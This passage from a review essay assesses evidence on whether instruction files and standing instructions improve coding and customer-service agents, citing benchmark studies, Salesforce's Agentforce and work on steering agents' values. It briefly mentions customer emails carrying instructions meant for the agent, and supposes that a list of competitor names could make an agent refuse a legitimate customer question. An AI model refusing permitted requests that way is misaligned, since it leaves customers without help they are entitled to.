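Adding more text to an instruction file doesn't reliably help, even when the file is the model's only source of information. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from an AGENTS.md alone. The researchers tried every combination of five kinds of content, such as an overview and descriptions of functions. 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. GPT-5.4 did best when given steps for rebuilding the library, and adding the other kinds of content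 didn't reliably improve the results.

The general quality of the files doesn't explain the differences either. Khatri rated the three files good or excellent, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between file length and success. Even a plausible rule can do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a line about unique keys lowered Codex CLI's hidden-test score.

### Whether tests measure the right thing

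Defenders of instruction files can reply that these experiments measure the wrong outcome. In the invoice project, an endpoint in the wrong source file still returns the right invoice and passes every test, so the success rate stays the same even when an instruction file gets the agent to put the endpoint in the right place. In SWE-CC, too, patches that passed the tests still broke several of the project's rules.

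*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that when Claude Code's pull requests needed revision, it was often because they didn't meet the project's standards. An instruction file that prevented some of these revisions could easily save more than it costs. On CTXBench, the developers' files added about 15 cents per task to the cost of running Claude Code. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a file breaks even when it saves nine seconds of review per task.

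The reply is reasonable, but it substitutes an effect that nobody has measured well for one that has been measured. It also doesn't apply to every line of an instruction file. Overviews and testing commands are meant to help the agent finish its task, so the success rate is a fair test of them.

### Merge rates

The share of agents' pull requests that maintainers accept should reflect conventions as well as working code. Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, found in a first exploration that projects whose merge rate rose had substantially longer instruction files, with more sections. This association doesn't establish that longer files cause more merges, because several other things affect the rate:

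- **Experience with the agent.** *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. Projects accepted 37% of them when they had never seen the agent before, and 70% once they had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. A team may also add to its instruction file over that time.
- **The agent and the task.** In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), average acceptance ranged from 45% for Copilot to 83% for Codex, and maintainers accepted documentation more readily than new features. A project that changes its agent or the work it assigns will see its merge rate move.
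- **Merges without review.** *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that maintainers merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Such a merge reveals little about whether the code followed the rules.

Review habits have also changed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026. A comparison of merge rates before and after a project added its instruction file could therefore span two standards of review.

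### Code quality after a team adopts agents

The strongest field evidence for instruction files concerns the code itself. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source repositories before and after their first pull request from an agent and compared them with similar repositories that hadn't adopted an agent. They focused on projects whose first AI tool was an agent and split them by whether they had committed any configuration for AI tools, such as an instruction file, by November 2025.

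| Change after adopting agents | No configuration | With configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from an automatic checker | +24% | +14% |
| Lines of code added per month | +48% | +69% |

Repositories with configuration added more code, but the code's complexity grew only half as much. The paper therefore recommends writing rules and coding standards before or soon after a team starts using agents.

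The timing makes this hard to attribute to the files. In the main comparison, only 3.8% of the repositories with configuration, or about seven projects, had committed it before the month they adopted agents. The rest added it that month or later, so part of the measured change may have come before the file. The projects with configuration also had many more stars, and they may have had stricter reviewers or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge such explanations and present the result as a hypothesis.

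The gap between the two groups is also uncertain. Complexity clearly rose in both, but assuming the published estimates are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The two groups share comparison repositories, so a proper test could give a somewhat different result.

*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) proposes linking changes in instruction files to the quality of agents' later commits and the amount of rework. That would deal better with timing, but teams would still choose when to change their files. None of these studies ran a direct test of review effort, which would randomly assign the file to some tasks and have maintainers review the results without knowing which tasks had it.

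## Standing instructions for workplace agents

Agents also answer customers, sort email, draft documents and update business records. Their standing instructions rarely come from a single file. Suppose the company behind the invoice service has an agent that answers customers' emails. Five sources could shape its replies:

| Source | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's instructions | "Refund only orders less than 30 days old" | The team that set up the agent |
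| Personal preferences | "Keep drafts in my name short and informal" | The employee who uses it |
| Company policy | A twelve-page refund policy | Managers or lawyers, for human staff |
| Connected documents and records | Help pages, the customer's past orders | Many people, most of whom never think about the agent |
| Memory | "This customer prefers a phone call" | The agent itself |

The administrator's instructions and the employee's preferences are usually short enough to load in every conversation. A long policy more often stays in a searchable store, so the agent has to recognise when to search it. Connected records can also contain text from strangers, such as a customer's email with instructions that the agent shouldn't follow.

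Agentforce, a platform for building customer service and sales agents from the software company Salesforce, shows how many layers one product can have. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, lists six levels of control, from least to most:

1. No instructions, so the model chooses among the available actions by itself
2. Instructions in ordinary language
3. Grounding, which supplies the company's own data and documents
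4. Variables, which hold facts such as an order number
5. Deterministic actions, which run the same way every time
6. Agent Script, a language for fixing the order of steps

Only the second level closely resembles an AGENTS.md file. Salesforce describes such instructions as a prompt about how to respond, when to look things up and how to handle ambiguity. It recommends them when customers' requests may be too varied to write a rule for each.

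### What a repository provides

When someone changes AGENTS.md, the project's history shows who did it and when, and a colleague can review the change before it takes effect. Many of the file's rules are also easy to test.

Workplace instructions can have the same protection if a company keeps them in files. Salesforce argues that agents should be versioned files that teams can test and audit like software. According to Salesforce (2025), developers can write Agent Script in an ordinary code editor, and a compiler turns it into a graph of steps that the agent follows.

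But the agent also reads the refund policy, the help pages and its own memory, which can all change while the script stays the same, so it may reply differently than it did when tested. Replies are also harder to check than code, since a polite and accurate email can take many forms. And nobody can take back a sent email the way a developer can revert a bad commit.

### Following written policy

The best-known tests of customer service agents are the tau-bench family, in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer while following a written policy. Harness-IF (Huang et al.) reports that most benchmarks of this kind score a whole session only by whether the task succeeded. It says that tau²-bench, the successor to the original, only partly scores individual rules and doesn't control for what models would do without the rules. A company therefore can't tell from a high score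 which rules its agent will break. For example, an agent could refund the right amount but skip a required identity check.

Harness-IF has an exploratory set of 40 cases outside coding, which does score individual rules. The same 12 models attempted each case three times, and 1,428 of the 1,440 runs were valid. GPT-5.5 followed the most rules (84.8%) and StepFun Flash the fewest (65.8%). Results varied by field:

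| Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | StepFun Flash | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 90.2% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| Legal and compliance | 84.8% | 80.2% | 65.7% | 73.9% |
| Marketing | 84.9% | 75.6% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Customer support | 80.5% | 76.8% | 64.3% | 71.5% |
| Research and academic writing | 83.7% | 77.3% | 58.4% | 69.6% |

Each field has only eight cases, so the order of the fields could change with different cases. The rates look similar to those for coding, but the two sets use different rules and averaging methods. Claude Opus 4.7 led on coding and came third here, so strong coding results don't guarantee the best results on office work.

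Most of these cases required written text, so they are better evidence of whether an agent keeps to a required format or tone than of whether it would follow a refund procedure in a live system. The researchers also didn't report separate results in this set for rules that go against the agent's default behavior, so agents may have complied with some rules only because they would have acted that way anyway.

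Confidentiality rules may weaken over a conversation. MarTech's *Study shows AI agents struggle with CRM and confidentiality* describes tests of agents that work with customer records. Telling the agents to protect private information made them less effective at their tasks, and the protection wore off in long conversations. This weakening resembles the decline McMillan measured within coding sessions and the lost instruction in the OpenClaw email case.

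There is less evidence about standing instructions for workplace agents than for coding agents, partly because companies seldom publish these instructions and even more rarely publish the conversations that followed. Researchers studying coding agents can collect thousands of instruction files and commits from public repositories. There is no workplace equivalent of the commit study by Voria and colleagues or of the experiments that ran the same tasks with and without a project's real instruction file. Most of what outsiders know about real deployments comes from vendors and the press.

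### Agentforce and the missing surveys

In December 2025, Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin reported for The Information that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), Wallstreetcn's summary of their article, reports that Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, the chief technology officer of Agentforce, said models begin to omit instructions when they receive more than eight.

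Another account, *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, attributes this finding to customers instead. Neither account names a model, describes the instructions or gives any data, so eight is better read as a rule of thumb than a measured limit. The studies of instruction counts suggest that the limit depends on how hard the instructions are, so no single number could be right.

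The report also describes Vivint, a home security company that uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint instructed the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but it sometimes didn't, and the report doesn't explain why. Vivint and Salesforce then set up triggers that send the survey automatically. A year before the report, Salesforce's *Agentforce Brings Vivint Customer Service Teams 24/7 Support* (2024) had presented the deployment as an improvement for customers.

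These accounts don't connect the missing surveys to the number of instructions. The agent may instead have lost track of the survey by the end of a long conversation. In an October post that Wallstreetcn cites, Salesforce executive Phil Mui described such "drift" in an agent that was supposed to guide customers through a form but lost focus when they asked about something else. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes the same problem in an agent that quizzed the company's own sales staff on new products and gradually departed from its purpose.

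Agent Script is Salesforce's broader remedy. The company introduced it in October 2025, two months before the report, so the bad publicity can't have prompted it. Salesforce engineers explain that they divide a complex job among small subagents and let fixed logic control the transitions between them. For a refund, the division of labour might look like this (a sketch, not real Agent Script):

```
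1. Model:    recognise that the customer wants a refund
2. Program:  look up the order and calculate its age
3. Program:  if it is 30 days old or more, go to step 5
4. Program:  issue the refund
5. Model:    explain the outcome and answer questions
6. Program:  when the conversation closes, send the survey
```

The 30-day limit and the survey no longer depend on the model's compliance. The first step still depends on the model, because the wrong procedure will run if it misunderstands the email. The survey trigger works like a hook in a coding harness and has a similar weakness. Without an exception, it would send a survey even to a customer who has just reported a burglary.

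Salesforce disputes how the press interpreted its move towards fixed steps. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that a spokesperson denied the company was backtracking on language models and said it was being more intentional about their use. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the strategy was about control, not lost trust. But he conceded that models' ability to reason consistently "can waver" as workflows get more complex, and added that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

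In its reply, Salesforce therefore disputes the headline but largely accepts the problem. It also sells the remedy, so it benefits if customers believe that prompts alone aren't enough. The spokesperson's other figure, an expected 90% rise in resolved conversations over the financial year, measures how much customers use the agents, not how well they follow instructions.

Prohibitions also caused trouble. According to ZenML's *Scaling AI Agents Across Enterprise Sales and Customer Service Operations*, Salesforce told Agentforce not to discuss competitors and gave it a long list of their names, which backfired. Such a list could, for example, lead an agent to refuse a customer's legitimate question about connecting a competitor's calendar to Salesforce, because the question includes a forbidden name.

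### Values and preferences on the web

Companies also give agents goals that can't be scripted, such as "put the customer first". Researchers have tested whether agents act on abstract values, but they have not tested that slogan.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 14 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or buying headphones, on copies of six real websites. The prompt gave the agents' fictional user, Sarah, a broad value such as frugality or tradition, a concrete preference such as vegan food or low cost, or neither. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all of them old by now, and completed 427 valid runs.

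Stated values changed what agents chose. Agents given the value of frugality used discounts, and those given universalism (concern for all people and for nature) picked organic products. Agents usually turned a preference directly into a matching search or filter, but they had to interpret a value first. For example, an agent given the value of tradition decided to look for family-owned cafés and read the descriptions for signs of family ownership.

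Agents sometimes interpreted the values superficially. One reasoned that organic milk was innovative. Others set out to find a long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When the value was frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. So an agent can mention a value in its reasoning and still choose on other grounds.

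Agents also took fewer steps on pages with discount and bestseller badges. With a stated value, GPT-4o's average fell from 5.9 steps to 2.6 and Claude's from 6.4 to 3.4. The researchers adjusted for the type of task, but only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. Runs that matched the stated value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that contradicted it. The paper reports an effect size of 0.13 for this link, but the value calculated from its test statistic is about 0.03, so matching the stated value accounts for only roughly 3% of the variation in steps.

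Even when the prompt stated no values, agents favoured cheap and popular options, and all the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% on offer. An instruction to be frugal is therefore close to their default behaviour, while an instruction to prefer quality over price works more like a rule that goes against it. The main results don't include an overall compliance rate that would show how large the difference is.

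### Steering by prompt and by skill

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other without naming them. A model judge scored the agent's actions using criteria that psychologists had checked. In a comparison on two sets of values, the same model often had different priorities when acting as an agent than when answering multiple-choice questions. Asking an agent about its values may therefore tell a company little about how the agent will behave.

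The models' defaults were fairly similar. On a list of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked last for ten of the 14 models and no higher than twelfth for the rest. Concern for others ranked in the top three for ten models. If these results carry over to customer service, an instruction to protect customers' privacy has more room to change what models do than a general instruction to care about customers, which may add little.

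Dong and colleagues then tried to reorder five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in three models. They chose target orders far from each model's own and delivered them through a prompt in a simple harness, or through a skill in Codex, Claude Code or OpenClaw. The published results imply these counts:

| Model | Values at their target rank, prompt | Values at their target rank, skill |
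|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 |

(The row for Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows from the averages and the other two rows.)

A random order would put one of the five values at its target rank on average, so the prompt's 1.3 is close to chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that skills steer agents more deeply than prompts do.

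The comparison is biased towards skills, however, because the skill column uses the best of three harnesses for each model, while the prompt had only one. The harness alone also has a large effect. Without any steering, moving GPT-5.4 from the simple harness to Codex raised its score for discomfort with ambiguity from 4.1 to 8.5. To find out whether the skill made the difference, the researchers would have to test the same text as a prompt and as a skill within one harness.

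### "Put the customer first"

Neither study tested a company slogan. Their instructions were easier to interpret because Gebreegziabher and colleagues defined each value in the prompt, and Dong and colleagues gave the model a complete order of priorities. "Put the customer first" includes neither a definition nor a complete order. If a customer wants a refund on day 31, an agent could read the slogan as a reason to pay or to explain the policy clearly and quickly. The slogan also doesn't specify which customer comes first when one asks about another's order.

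Salesforce's *Better LLM Agents for CRM Tasks* advises that telling agents how to solve a task usually helps more than telling them what task to solve. For the slogan, that could mean spelling out the cases the company cares about:

```
Put the customer first:
- If we caused the delay, offer store credit for orders up to
  45 days old.
- If you can't give a refund, say so in the first sentence and
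  explain who can review the decision.
- Never share one customer's order details with another, even
  to solve a problem faster.
```

The slogan might still help with cases that the list doesn't cover. A company could test this by running the same simulated conversations with the slogan alone, the list alone, both, and neither. Staff could then judge the replies without knowing which instructions produced them. The conversations should include customers whose interests conflict with the company's, because otherwise a polite agent will seem to put the customer first whatever its instructions are.
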